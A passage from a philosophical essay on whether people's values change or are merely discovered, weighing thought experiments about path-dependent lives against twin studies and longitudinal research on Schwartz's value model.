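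Philosophers disagree about how to describe masks. Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, argues that Lewis's analysis handles finks but fails with masks, and proposes a reformulation to handle both. Others say that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only when struck *without the packing*. Jahn and Beck made a similar argument about Barak's depression. Whichever description we prefer, a woman who avoids the beach because of her grief differs from one who has never cared about water, and we would miss the difference if we looked only at how they spend their evenings.

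Not every reliable pattern of behaviour comes from the person's own dispositions, either. Lewis describes Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to mess with because his very big brother is disposed to protect him. Similarly, the lodger who never eats bacon may abstain because of his landlady rather than any disposition of his own.

### Comparing paths

In the repaired test, we hold fixed a person's present evaluative dispositions, meaning what she tends to care about, what she finds it fitting to care about, and what she gives weight to in her decisions. We then imagine several lives in which her experiences differ in content or order but are equally informative, changing as little else as we can. If the lives end in different values, that is evidence of value change, because her starting dispositions and the facts together didn't settle which values she would end up with. If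 the lives differ only in how far she gets toward the same values, so that she sees at twenty-five in one life what she sees at fifty in another, that suggests value discovery.

Ines, a hypothetical nineteen-year-old, will spend one year counting seabirds on an almost empty island and another helping at her aunt's crowded guesthouse. She enjoys both parties and quiet Sundays. If asked which mattered more, she would shrug, and nothing in how she lives suggests an answer.

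Suppose the island comes first. She is lonely until about February. By the summer she is absorbed in the work, takes pride in her counts, and has begun to feel that a day alone is well spent. When she gets to the guesthouse, the chatter feels like an interruption. She does the job well and grows fond of her aunt, but she looks forward to leaving. At thirty she lives alone and has turned down a better-paid job because she would have had to share an office.

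Suppose the guesthouse comes first. She does the same work and hears the same chatter, but she hasn't yet learned to enjoy long silences, so the chatter doesn't feel like an interruption. By summer she has begun to feel that a day when nobody needed her is wasted. On the island she counts the birds just as accurately, and in the evenings she writes long letters to her aunt. At thirty she runs her own guesthouse and has turned down a better-paid job because she would have had to work alone.

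Both women know what the island and the guesthouse are like, and nobody drugged or bullied either of them. One has come to value solitude for its own sake, and the other company. The process is path-dependent, meaning its end point depends on which experiences occur or, as here, on their order. Since nothing about Ines at nineteen favoured either outcome, it is natural to conclude that she acquires a new value in both lives.

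This conclusion depends on what she was like at nineteen as well as on the difference between the two lives. If she had always left parties early and kept her Sundays to herself, we might say that she discovers a love of solitude in the life that starts on the island and loses it in the other. The two lives would still end differently, and a value would still change in the second, which would still count against the strictest fixed-value view. But if she actually went to the island first, her values might have stayed the same.

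Or suppose that this more solitary Ines ends up living alone whichever year comes first. If she starts at the guesthouse, she is exhausted by Christmas and blames the long hours. She doesn't understand what was wrong until she is on the island. The order affects only when she finds out, as we would expect if she is discovering a value.

Nobody can live both lives, so in practice we have to compare people who started out alike and draw on what we know about how particular experiences affect people. The test will therefore rarely give a certain answer about one person.

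The test is also lopsided, because a person's values may change even if every path would have led to the same result. The boy would have fallen in love in every life he could have led. Lewis describes a glass that, when struck, would lose one basis of its fragility and gain another just in time to break. Its breaking wouldn't manifest the fragility it had before it was struck. Something similar might happen to a man who gives to the poor because God commands it, then loses his faith at a funeral and begins to give because people are hungry. He gives as much as ever, but one final value has replaced another. So it is fairly good evidence of change when different paths lead to different values, but weaker evidence of discovery when they lead to the same ones. Whether all reasonable paths would lead to the same values after enough reflection is a further question.

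Someone who believes values are fixed may deny that Ines's two lives are equally informative. Living on an island after a year in a guesthouse isn't the same experience as living there before it, and perhaps Ines learns in one life that solitude suits her and in the other that company does. But if she learns the truth in both, then what suits her depends on the order of the two years, and at nineteen there was no fact about whether solitude or company suited her. If she learns the truth in only one, the believer should say which, and identify something about Ines at nineteen that makes that lesson true.

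He could instead predict that one of them will change her mind. If both women were living alone after another ten years of mixed experience, we might well say that the one with the guesthouse had been slower to find out what she valued. But we would still have to check that those ten years had not created her love of solitude.

He could also suggest that Ines's whole pattern of possible responses stays fixed, so that she was always someone who would come to love solitude if the island came first and company if the guesthouse did. No result could count against this, because the pattern already includes every result. It may be true, but it describes how Ines acquires values. Similarly, a newly made glass joint was always going to be more fragile if it cooled quickly and less fragile if a glassblower annealed it, but we can't infer from this how fragile it was while it was molten. Ines doesn't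 care about the pattern and has never considered it when making a decision, so on the account of valuing given earlier, it isn't one of her values.

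## Whether children already hold their adult values

Ammann begins her defence of value malleability with growing up, the most familiar case in which a person's values seem to change. If values were fixed, she points out, children would already have all the values they will have as adults, which she finds very hard to believe. Believers in fixed values have a reply, and its strength depends partly on what psychologists have learned about children.

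### The argument from growing up

Ammann starts by observing that adults hold values they seem to have lacked as children. An eight-year-old usually has no view about whether to marry, whether a country needs an army, or whether capitalism is good, but thirty years later she may care a great deal about all three.

Someone who believes values are fixed could object that she already held these values latently at eight. (A separate objection is that they are only means to something she already wanted.) Ammann replies that a latent value would always have to develop into its adult form, and that children's values don't develop that way.

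The word "invariably" makes the condition too strong, since a latent value can stay hidden for life, as Marta's love of open water might have done. A weaker condition is enough for the argument, that a latent value wouldn't have developed into a different one if the person had lived a different life and learned just as much.

Ammann's example is a child who finds every form of violence atrocious. She may grow up to be a pacifist, or she may come to defend the state's monopoly on force because she thinks many more people would get hurt without strong police. Her childhood horror of violence fits both outcomes about equally well.

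A weakness of the example as Ammann describes it is that both adults may want less violence and disagree only about how to achieve it. If so, the right information would bring them to agree, and Ruth's final values would be the same in both lives. To rule this out, suppose both adults know that sending armed police into a town will lead to one death and save ten lives. The defender of the state sends them in, but the pacifist refuses because she thinks she mustn't kill even to prevent killing. The defender wants as little violence as possible, while the pacifist wants to have no part in it. At eight, Ruth had never had to choose between these, and whatever made her cry over a playground fight may not have determined which she would choose.

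### Whether latent values predict anything

Ruth's childhood values may have contained her adult ones, even if they didn't have to. Ammann distinguishes two reasons why we might be unable to say what Ruth will value: the answer exists but we don't know it, or it hasn't been settled yet. Parents who haven't had a scan may not know whether to expect a boy or a girl, although the answer already exists. They may also not know whether the child will grow up speaking Dutch or Portuguese because they haven't decided where to live, and examining the child wouldn't tell them.

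If Ruth's future values are like the baby's sex, they are already settled and we just don't know them yet, so the fixed-value view may be right. If they are like the language the baby will speak, her development is still open, and growing up will change her values.

Ammann objects that the idea of latent values explains very little. It adds something unobservable to our picture of Ruth without helping us predict what she will become. Whether she becomes a pacifist or a police commissioner, we can say that she was always one at heart. Ammann also finds it hard to imagine how anyone could know enough to justify treating a child as though her future values were already settled.

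This is a fair complaint about the bare claim that latent values exist, but it doesn't refute the claim. Mendel couldn't see the hereditary factors he inferred from his peas, but they were worth believing in because he could use them to predict how many plants in the next generation would have white flowers. Latent values could be worth believing in for a similar reason, if their defenders say where the values come from.

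People who think children already hold their adult values might say that children inherit those values with their genes. Identical twins should then end up with the same values, even if their lives differ. Or they might say that temperament and early upbringing settle a child's values by about age seven. What the child cares about at seven, if we could measure it well, should then predict what she will care about later. Psychologists have collected evidence on both versions.

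### Twin studies of values

Most of this research uses psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 1992 model, which sorts ten broad values into four groups. Self-enhancement (power and achievement) conflicts with self-transcendence (caring about people close to oneself and about everyone else). Openness to change (independence, excitement and usually pleasure) conflicts with conservation (tradition, conformity and security).

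Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015), in *Values in Middle Childhood*, studied 174 pairs of seven-year-old twins in Israel, 62 of them identical. An experimenter showed each child twenty cartoons of the same character doing things such as helping others, observing the rules, or being rich and powerful. The child then sorted the cartoons by how important they were to her, and could call only two "very important". Her twin did the task separately, with a different experimenter.

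The children's answers followed much the same pattern of harmony and conflict as adults' answers. This qualifies Ammann's starting point, since at this level of generality seven-year-olds already hold the values that adults hold, and differ from one another in how much weight they give each. But Ruth's choice is more specific. Even if she ranked helping others first at both seven and forty, we couldn't tell from that whether she would send in the police.

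To estimate the influence of genes, researchers compare identical twins, who share their genetic sequence, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genetic differences between people. Let *A* be the share of the variation among children that comes from genetic differences, *C* the share from surroundings that make twins alike, and *E* the remainder, which includes experiences that only one twin has and measurement error. The correlation should then be *A* + *C* for identical twins and ½*A* + *C* for fraternal twins. So *A* is twice the difference between the two correlations, and *E* is one minus the correlation for identical twins. These estimates depend on what the University of Gothenburg calls the equal environments assumption, that both kinds of twins share environmental influences to the same degree.

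For self-enhancement, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.28, so *A* is 0.34, *C* is 0.11 and *E* is 0.55. Uzefovsky and colleagues fitted a full statistical model and got nearly the same figures. The model fitted about as well without *C*, so they dropped it, which raised the genetic share to 0.47. The table gives their results for all four groups of values, with 95% confidence intervals for the full model.

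| Values | Identical twins' correlation | Fraternal twins' correlation | Genetic share, full model | Genetic share, final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.33 (0.00–0.61) | 0.47 |
| Self-transcendence | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.29 (0.00–0.48) | 0.29 |
| Conservation | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.31 (0.00–0.48) | 0.31 |
| Openness to change | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.00 (0.00–0.40) | none |

In the full model, every interval for the genetic share includes zero. The researchers argue that their sample was still large enough, because identical twins were much more alike than fraternal twins on most of the values. The general pattern across several studies is safer to rely on than any one of these numbers.

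The pattern recurs. Knafo and Spinath (2011), in *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, studied 271 pairs of German twins aged seven to eleven. They estimated heritability, the share of variation due to genes, at 0.34 for openness versus conservation and 0.49 for self-transcendence versus self-enhancement. The rest came from influences the twins didn't share and from error. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of all published twin studies of values, reports statistically significant heritabilities of 24.5 to 85.7 per cent. Leaving out the non-significant estimates makes the range look higher than it is. The review also found that unshared environment contributed to every value.

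Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, added the twins' parents to the comparison. They asked 399 pairs of German twins aged seven to eleven, and their parents, how much they resembled people who held various values. Across eight values, genes accounted for an average of 26 per cent of the variation, ranging from none for security to 47 per cent for achievement. Influences unique to each child, together with measurement error, accounted for an average of 65 per cent. Correcting for the questionnaire's unreliability changed these averages to 37 and 50 per cent.

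These results are evidence against the claim that genes fix a child's values. Identical twins in the German families correlated at only 0.19 for security, and the highest correlation, for benevolence, was 0.50. Measurement error would keep the correlations below 1 even if the twins' values were identical, but it doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. Identical twins raised in the same home by the same parents often care about different things by the age of nine.

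A defender of latent values can reply that age nine is too early to look for them, because latent values wouldn't have appeared yet. If so, genes should matter more as people get older, and for some values they do. Uzefovsky and colleagues cite a study that followed the same twins from adolescence into young adulthood, in which the heritability of religious values rose from 29 to 41 per cent. They suggest that older children have more freedom to "express their genetic inclinations", which sounds much like latent values emerging.

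But 41 per cent is still far from a fixed outcome, and heritability doesn't always rise. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, a study of twins and their families, deals with attitudes closer to Ruth's case. Right-wing authoritarianism, roughly support for strict authority and conventional rules, varied more among young adults than among adolescents. The researchers had expected a growing genetic influence to explain the increase, but they traced it to surroundings the twins shared.

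### What a heritability figure means

A heritability of 47 per cent describes the differences among the children in a sample, not the share of a particular girl's ambition that comes from her genes. The figure would change if the children's circumstances changed. If every child in a country went to the same kind of school and lived in the same kind of home, the remaining differences among them would be more heritable, even though school and home had affected them all.

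For the same reason, a high heritability estimate is compatible with a great deal of change. Height is highly heritable, yet in many countries people are much taller than their great-grandparents were. Similarly, a society might teach all its children to care more about others and less about power without altering which children care most. Kandler and colleagues think something like this may happen, because the children and parents in their study both rated benevolence high and power lowest. Comparing twins reveals little about influences that affect everyone equally.

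A low figure also doesn't show that a value is malleable. If all children were certain to develop the same attachment to their families, there would be no differences for genes to explain, and the heritability would be undefined. Careless answers also lower the figure, because the method counts them as part of *E*. Someone who believes values are fixed can therefore accept a low heritability, but can't easily explain why identical twins would differ in what they value without giving up the idea that the values are in their genes.

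Even where genes make a difference, they may do so through experience. Uzefovsky and colleagues imagine a naturally curious child whose parents and teachers notice and encourage her curiosity. She comes to value independence partly because of how they treat her. Her identical twin, if equally curious, will probably get similar encouragement, so the method will count the effects of that encouragement as genetic. Yet if the adults had ignored or punished her curiosity, she might have come to value something else.

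Children may inherit temperaments rather than values. Some people need more excitement than others from an early age, and this may be one reason why some come to value an adventurous life. But a restless toddler doesn't think that adventure is worth having, plan for it, or regard her restlessness as appropriate. Ruth may have been born easily frightened by loud noises and angry faces. If we knew that, we might predict better than chance that she would dislike violence. That would answer Ammann's complaint that latent values predict nothing, but a fearful temperament can predict a dislike of violence without itself being that value.

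The small estimates for shared environment also need care, because they may understate how much the family that raises a child affects her values. Uzefovsky and colleagues found that seven-year-olds from religious families gave more weight to conservation than other children did (3.35 against 3.13 on a five-point scale) and less to openness. They suggest that religion promotes these priorities, since children this young have little say in how religious their families are. Yet their twin model put the effect of shared environment on conservation at zero. Both findings can be right, because the interval for that estimate runs up to 0.32, which allows for some effect of shared environment, or because religious parents may pass on some of their conservatism genetically.

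Kandler and colleagues conclude that children resemble their parents in values mainly because they share genes. The essay *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* explains why such conclusions can be fragile. If culture passes from parents to children in the same proportion as genes, researchers can't separate the two without studying families that have been separated, for example by adoption. So these studies don't show that parents have little influence on what their children come to value.

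### Following the same children over several years

Perhaps a person's experiences up to the age of seven, rather than her genes, fix her values. This would explain how identical twins can differ, since one of them may have had a bad illness or a kinder nursery teacher. The fixed-value view would then apply only to the years after seven, because it concedes that experience formed her values before then. Studies that question the same children repeatedly pose some difficulty even for this weaker claim.

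Many children's priorities change in similar ways. Scholz-Kuhn, Makarova and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research in *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom* showing that caring for others becomes more important to children during the primary school years, while power and achievement become less important. Children starting school rank conservation above openness to change. At least in Western countries, this order usually reverses later, as they begin to want more independence.

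A child who gives little weight to making her own decisions at six and a lot at fourteen has changed her values, even if she was bound to, like the boy who fell in love. It is still a change if, as a believer in fixed values may say, it unfolds normally, like getting adult teeth, and on the same timetable for nearly everyone.

Children also change relative to one another. Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, questioned 465 Italian pupils four times between the ages of fifteen and eighteen, using a finer version of Schwartz's model with nineteen values. On average, dominance over others and the protection of nature gained importance relative to the other values, while benevolence, excitement and pleasure lost it. The correlation between a pupil's standing at the start and at the end was 0.30 for freedom of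 action and 0.56 for obeying rules, so the earlier answers accounted for about 9 per cent of the later differences between pupils on the first value and 31 per cent on the second.

Some of that movement is surely noise, since a tired fifteen-year-old may tick the wrong box. Nor did the pupils' values change completely. When Vecchione and colleagues compared each pupil's whole ordering of values with the later one, the average correlation was 0.66. But it fell to 0.45 for what was distinctive about the individual, because much of the apparent constancy came from teenagers ranking the values in broadly similar ways. The pupils were ordinary schoolchildren, not converts or survivors of disasters, so the study gives some support to the claim that values *usually* change, at least while people are growing up.

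Values tend to become more stable with age, according to the review *Value development from middle childhood to early adulthood*. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) found that adults' values continue to develop, but more slowly. These findings don't help us decide between the two views, because values could become more stable with age whether they were new or had been there all along.

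The most extensive study of who changes is *Value incoherence precedes value change*, by Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024). They combined thirteen samples from six countries, with 7,126 children and adolescents who had reported their values at least twice. They measured how far each participant's first answers departed from the usual pattern of compatible and conflicting values. For example, a boy who gives top importance both to obeying the rules and to deciding everything for himself would depart from it considerably. Participants whose first answers departed further from the pattern tended to change more afterwards, with average correlations from 0.15 to 0.40, depending on how the researchers measured the pattern and the change.

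On the fixed-value view, this boy might not have found out yet which of the two he cares about. But he might equally care about both, find that he can't have both, and give one up. He may also have answered carelessly the first time, in which case his answers would look incoherent and would probably differ the next time, even if his values stayed the same. Daniel and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't identify the mechanism. The results can be used to predict how much a child is likely to change, but not which value will prevail.

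More useful evidence suggests that what happens to children affects how their values develop. Scholz-Kuhn and colleagues describe a study in which Israeli adolescents who became less aggressive later gave more weight to caring for others. In a study of Italian adolescents, aggressive behaviour predicted less concern later for other people, order and tradition. One explanation is that people learn what matters to them partly by observing their own behaviour, so a boy who keeps fighting comes to think of himself as someone who doesn't mind it. Alternatively, a new group of friends might have changed both his behaviour and his values. Either way, his later values seem to depend on more than those he started with.

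### Tendencies that don't settle the outcome

The evidence fits a middle position, which Ammann also accepts. Children have early tendencies, some partly inherited, that make certain adult values more likely. Experience then affects which of the likely values they come to hold, and occasionally leads them to an unlikely one.

Ruth's horror of violence makes it unlikely that she will admire gangsters or enjoy watching people get hurt. Whether she becomes a pacifist may depend on what happens to her. In one life, she spends her summers with a grandmother who went to prison for refusing to fight, and by twenty she feels that taking up a weapon means becoming part of what she hates. In another, the police in her town go on strike when she is twelve, and for a week she listens to men breaking into the houses across the street. By twenty she feels that anyone who could have stopped them and didn't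 shares the blame. The two Ruths may both know all about conscientious objectors and police strikes and still disagree about whether to send in armed officers.

Ruth's childhood horror can't already have been both of the views she might end up with, because they conflict, and if it could equally have become either, it wasn't yet one of them. A believer in fixed values could still call it a latent form of whichever view she reaches, if "latent value" means any tendency that makes some adult values more likely than others. Children have latent values in that sense, but so do people whose values change. To defend anything stronger, he would have to find some fact about Ruth at eight that settles what she will think about the armed officers, regardless of whether she spends her summers with her grandmother or lives through the strike.

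## How psychologists measure value change over a lifetime

Psychologists ask people how much various things matter to them, then ask the same people again some years later. This is roughly the polling that a reader told Ammann would settle whether people's values change. The answers usually differ, but they can differ for several reasons. Suppose a woman rates "an exciting life" six out of seven at twenty and four at forty. She may care less about excitement. Or she may care as much as ever but now give everything a lower score. Or she may have been rating different things, because an exciting life meant hitchhiking to Istanbul when she was twenty and means changing jobs now.

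The language of a questionnaire alone can affect the answers. In *The Dual Route to Value Change*, Bardi and Goodwin describe a study of Chinese people fluent in English. Those who answered in English gave more weight to individualistic values than those who answered in Chinese. Bardi and Goodwin think English briefly brought to mind the values people associate with it. But the English words may have meant something slightly different from the Chinese ones, and we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

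Bardi and Goodwin define value change as a change in a value's importance, "evident in a change in the rating or ranking" that a person gives it on a questionnaire. They justify this by assuming that people know what their values are. The definition is practical for research, but it counts some discoveries as changes. Rafael, for example, was a football fan who thought he despised football. If he had filled in a questionnaire about sport before and after somebody pointed out his enthusiasm, his rating of football would have jumped, although he valued it just as much both times.

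### Schwartz's circle of values

Most of the research on adults, like the studies of children, uses Schwartz's model. The table lists his ten values, with examples of what someone who rates each highly cares about.

| Group | Value | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Deciding for oneself, being creative |
| | Stimulation | Taking risks, trying new things |
| | Hedonism | Having fun, enjoying life |
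| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Being successful, getting ahead |
| | Power | Leading, being in charge |
| Conservation | Security | Safety, a stable government |
| | Conformity | Obeying rules, behaving properly |
| | Tradition | Keeping up religion and customs |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Helping the people around one |
| | Universalism | Equal treatment for everyone, protecting nature |

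Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, where neighbouring values tend to favour the same actions and values on opposite sides tend to favour opposite ones. Hedonism lies between openness to change and self-enhancement, so researchers sometimes put it in either group. Bardi, Lee and colleagues, in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, give the example of an employee whose boss asks him to do something he objects to. If he complies, he acts on conformity and security but against self-direction. He can care about both freedom and obedience without contradiction, but he will keep running into situations where he has to choose between them.

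Smallenbroek and colleagues describe the two main questionnaires. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 57 terms from −1, "opposed to my values", to 7, "of supreme importance". The Portrait Values Questionnaire describes people with various goals and asks respondents how similar they are to each one. This format is easier for children and others who find abstract terms difficult.

Researchers average the items that belong to each value and usually subtract the person's average across all the items. The result shows how important the value is to that person compared with the others. This corrects for someone who has started giving lower ratings in general. It also removes shifts that affect every value at once. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, found such a shift in the Netherlands, where people rated every value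 lower when unemployment was higher. Perhaps they did care less about everything, but a gloomy mood seems more likely.

Subtracting a person's average rating makes their relative scores add up to zero, so one score can't rise without others falling. Suppose Bob comes to value compassion and cares as much as before about everything else, so his rating for benevolence rises by one point and his ratings for the other nine values stay the same. His average rises by 0.1, so his relative score for benevolence rises by 0.9 and each of the others falls by 0.1. Bob has added a value without displacing any, which Ammann calls development, but his relative scores look as if compassion has partly replaced his other values.

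The questionnaires are also very general. No item mentions the violin, so the girl who gave up veterinary work for music might have the same ten scores before and after. And people rate how important something is to them without saying whether they value it for its own sake. A man may rate success highly only because he wants the money it brings. If he inherits a fortune and his rating falls, the things he values for their own sake may not have changed.

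### Changes in a group and changes in its members

Psychologists distinguish mean-level change, a change in a group's average, from rank-order stability, the degree to which people keep their places relative to one another. In this invented example, four people rate the importance of security on a six-point scale at age twenty. The last two columns show two ways they might answer at thirty.

| | Age 20 | Age 30, if all move up | Age 30, if they trade places |
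|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Carl | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Dina | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Average | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Correlation with age 20 | | 1 | −1 |

If all four people's ratings rise by one point, the average rises by a point, but the correlation between the earlier and later ratings is perfect because the differences between people haven't changed. If they swap ratings with one another, the average stays the same even though every person's rating has changed. So neither a high correlation nor a steady average shows that people kept their values. Psychologists also measure profile stability, the correlation between a person's whole ordering of values at one time and the same person's ordering at another.

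### Changes in the measure

In 1976, the organisational researcher Robert Golembiewski and his colleagues distinguished three ways answers to the same question can change. In *alpha change*, the thing measured has gone up or down, and people understand the question and use the scale as before. In *beta change*, people have recalibrated the scale. A student who rates helping others six out of seven might give herself a four after a year working beside hospice nurses, although she helps people as much as ever and cares as much about it. In *gamma change*, people have come to understand the thing being measured differently, as the woman did with "an exciting life".

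Researchers on quality of life have a similar problem, because people with serious illnesses often rate their lives about as highly as healthy people do. In 1999, Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz explained this partly by *response shift*, a change in the standard people judge by. Patients may recalibrate the scale, reprioritise the parts of life that matter to them, or reconceptualise what a good life is. A man who can no longer climb mountains may begin to care more about his friends.

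Reprioritisation complicates a comparison of that man's quality of life before and after his illness, but it is what someone studying values should look for. Reconceptualisation is less straightforward. Clara might rate honesty six out of seven at fifteen and again at thirty, having decided in between that misleading people is also dishonest. A psychologist who noticed that she now means something else by "honesty" would say that the two ratings aren't comparable. But if Clara has come to care about something she used to be indifferent to, her values have changed in a way that the two identical ratings don't show.

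One way to detect recalibration is to ask people to rate their earlier selves and compare these ratings with the ones they gave at the time. This is risky for values. The violinist who believes at thirty that she always cared most about music will give her seven-year-old self a high score, and researchers using this method will mistake her altered memory for a correction to her original rating.

Researchers can also test for *measurement invariance*, meaning that the answers relate to the underlying value in the same way each time. They assume that a person's answer to an item is

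*x* = *τ* + *λv* + *e*,

where *v* is how strongly she holds the value, *λ* is how closely the item follows it, *τ* is the answer they would expect from someone for whom *v* is zero, and *e* is error. They then check whether *λ* and *τ* are the same for each item in every wave of the survey. If people begin to think of obedience as something for dogs, "obedient" may no longer go together with "polite" and "proper", and its *λ* will fall. If they merely become reluctant to admit to it, its *τ* will fall. If both stay the same for every item, researchers treat a change in the average answers as a change in *v*.

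Smallenbroek and Stanciu ran this test on their Dutch data and found that invariance held for universalism, benevolence, conformity and achievement. They didn't test their other scales, which had only one or two items each. For hedonism, the only item was "a comfortable life".

Even a scale that passes the test may mislead. If people rate "obedient", "polite" and "proper" one point lower because all three words have begun to sound old-fashioned, the equation can't distinguish this from caring less about conformity. The test detects only shifts that affect some items more than others.

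### What happens to adults' answers

Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times, four years apart. The rank-order correlations averaged 0.69 over the first interval and 0.77 over the second, so the participants' positions relative to one another became more stable. On average, conservation, self-transcendence and power became more important to them and achievement became less so. Power and achievement both belong to self-enhancement, so a combined score would have partly hidden their opposite changes.

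Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and found their priorities highly stable. Later researchers disagree about the direction of the changes that did occur. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, cite the study as showing that people came to value self-transcendence and conservation more. Smallenbroek and Stanciu say that individuals' ratings of both fell over time, as did their ratings of openness and self-enhancement, although older people rated self-transcendence and conservation higher than younger people did. The ratings were not adjusted by subtracting each person's average, so if all four groups of values fell together, people may well have just started giving lower ratings overall.

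Leijen and colleagues used a Dutch panel of 1,599 people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, who answered the same questions seven times between 2008 and 2020. The rank-order correlation over the whole twelve years averaged 0.44. The profile correlation averaged 0.61, and was lowest among Millennials, at 0.48, and highest among baby boomers, at 0.64. Profile correlations also varied widely between individuals, with a quarter of respondents above 0.84 and another quarter below 0.47.

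The twelve-year correlation of 0.44 probably overstates how much people's priorities changed, because the correlation over a single year, from 2008 to 2009, was already as low as 0.53. If lasting changes of that size had accumulated every year, the twelve-year correlation would have been almost zero, so most of the difference between answers a year apart can't be lasting change. Some of it is careless answering. But in other studies, answers given four to six weeks apart correlated at about 0.75 to 0.9, so some of it may be priorities varying around a personal average, as Bardi and Goodwin suggest. Dividing 0.44 by 0.53 removes all the one-year variation and gives a twelve-year correlation of about 0.83 for the lasting part of people's priorities. That figure is a little too high, since some lasting change happens within a year, but it is probably closer to the truth than 0.44.

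Smallenbroek and Stanciu used the same panel but kept people who had missed some surveys, which gave them 10,860 respondents aged 25 to 70. They report that about half of the variation in the answers is within individuals. That half includes all the year-to-year fluctuation, so it doesn't mean that half of people's values changed. Individual differences in steady trends accounted for only 1 to 2 per cent of the variation. In Germany, Smallenbroek and colleagues found that these differences accounted for around 5 per cent, or 10 per cent for conservation in the larger of their two samples.

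The average Dutch adult's values changed slowly. Universalism rose by 0.021 standard deviations a year, and stimulation and achievement each fell by 0.015. Over eleven years, universalism rose by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the original distribution to about the 59th percentile. Stimulation and achievement fell faster in younger adults and had nearly stopped falling in older adults.

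Changes over longer periods can be larger. The bigger German sample covers 7,833 people, though only about a fifth of them were followed for the full 26 years. Between the ages of about 21 and 45, their average score for openness to change fell by 0.43 points on a four-point scale, or roughly 0.7 of the initial standard deviation. Conservation rose by almost as much. But this survey measured conservation by asking how important people found a happy relationship and having children. Smallenbroek and colleagues gave these items and a standard Schwartz questionnaire to another 1,027 Germans, and concluded that the items are an acceptable measure of conservation. Still, people who become parents may rate having children as more important without coming to value tradition or social order more.

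How researchers assign items to values also affects the results. Leijen and colleagues used "social recognition" as their only measure of power, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu counted it towards achievement. The two teams also put "freedom" under different values, which may be one reason Leijen and colleagues found that self-direction rose in most generations and Smallenbroek and Stanciu found that it didn't. The largest change Leijen and colleagues found in any generation was a fall in stimulation of about half a point among Millennials, based on 106 people's ratings of "an exciting life".

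Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, make a similar point with data from 80,814 people who took an online quiz to find out which *Star Wars* characters they resembled. Items measuring the same value often had different age patterns, and combining them into one score hid those differences. The security score, for instance, combined being organised with wanting a stable government, and people who cared about one often didn't care about the other.

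Everyone took that quiz only once, so the results show how people of different ages differ, not how anyone changed. In the Dutch panel, younger generations gave hedonism much more weight than older ones, but Leijen and colleagues found that no generation's average rating changed over the twelve years. Apparently the older generations had grown up caring less about pleasure and a comfortable life, the two items that made up the hedonism score. A single poll might have suggested instead that people lose interest in pleasure as they age.

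This evidence suggests that most adults' measured priorities change over their lives, and change more in their twenties than in their fifties. The changes are usually small, and few people reverse their priorities.

In four studies in different countries, Bardi and colleagues found that when a value became more important to someone, its neighbours on Schwartz's circle tended to rise slightly and the opposite values tended to fall. Vecchione and colleagues later found the same pattern in the young adults they studied. Random answers wouldn't produce it. Subtracting each person's average rating wouldn't either, because that lowers the other nine values equally, wherever they are on the circle.

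### Whether people change to fit their lives or choose lives that fit them

In one of those studies, which followed Australian adults for two years, Bardi and colleagues found that people who went through more life-changing events changed their values more. Once the researchers took events into account, age made only a marginal difference. So young people's values may change more partly because more happens to them, although changes in values could also cause the events. For example, a woman who has stopped caring about her career may resign and move to the country, which would count as two life events on the questionnaire.

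If nurses care more about helping people than bankers do, nursing may have made them care more, or they may have become nurses because they already did. Psychologists call the first possibility socialisation and the second selection, and only the first is a change in values. In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues looked for both among new police recruits, psychology and business students, and Polish migrants to Britain. They measured people's values soon after the transition began and again later. In all three groups, people's values already suited their new setting at the first measurement. Socialisation was more evident when the transition changed more of a person's life, so it was clearest among the migrants.

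Bardi and colleagues sensibly suggest that migration changes more of a person's life than a new job does. A police officer who values independence may have little use for it on duty, but he can still choose how to spend his weekends, so he doesn't need to value it less. A migrant changes her job, friends, language and doctor all at once, which leaves fewer parts of her life where she can go on as before.

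Because the first questionnaire came shortly after each transition began, some of the apparent selection may have been fast socialisation. A police recruit may also begin to think like an officer as soon as he decides to apply. But if most of the fit existed beforehand, comparing people in different occupations greatly exaggerates how much their occupations changed them.

People's values can change in a new setting without becoming more like those of the people around them. Ingrian Finns who moved from Russia to Finland came to value security more, although Finns don't rate it especially highly. Bardi and colleagues attribute this to the migrants feeling less safe. People usually come to care less about a value they can't act on, but Bardi and Goodwin think the need for security works more like hunger, growing stronger when it isn't met.

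Becoming a parent may also change people's values. Bardi and Goodwin cite a study in which men's and women's values differed more after they had children. They also describe an experiment in which British students who imagined having a child gave more weight to self-transcendence. Parents think about their children most days, so some of the difference between parents and other people may come from what each group is thinking about when they answer the questionnaire.

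### Two routes to a new priority

Bardi and Goodwin propose that values can change by an automatic route or an effortful one. They illustrate the automatic route with a woman who has just moved from a collectivist country to an individualist one. Her flatmate suggests a day at a spa. Because he asks in the local language, the question makes her think of things she associates with that language, such as enjoying herself, before she has thought about the cost. She goes, and the association gets slightly stronger. One such experience isn't enough to change her values, but if the language, advertisements and her colleagues' conversation keep prompting the same ideas, enjoyment may gradually become one of the things she normally considers. She doesn't resist the change because she never notices that a value is at stake.

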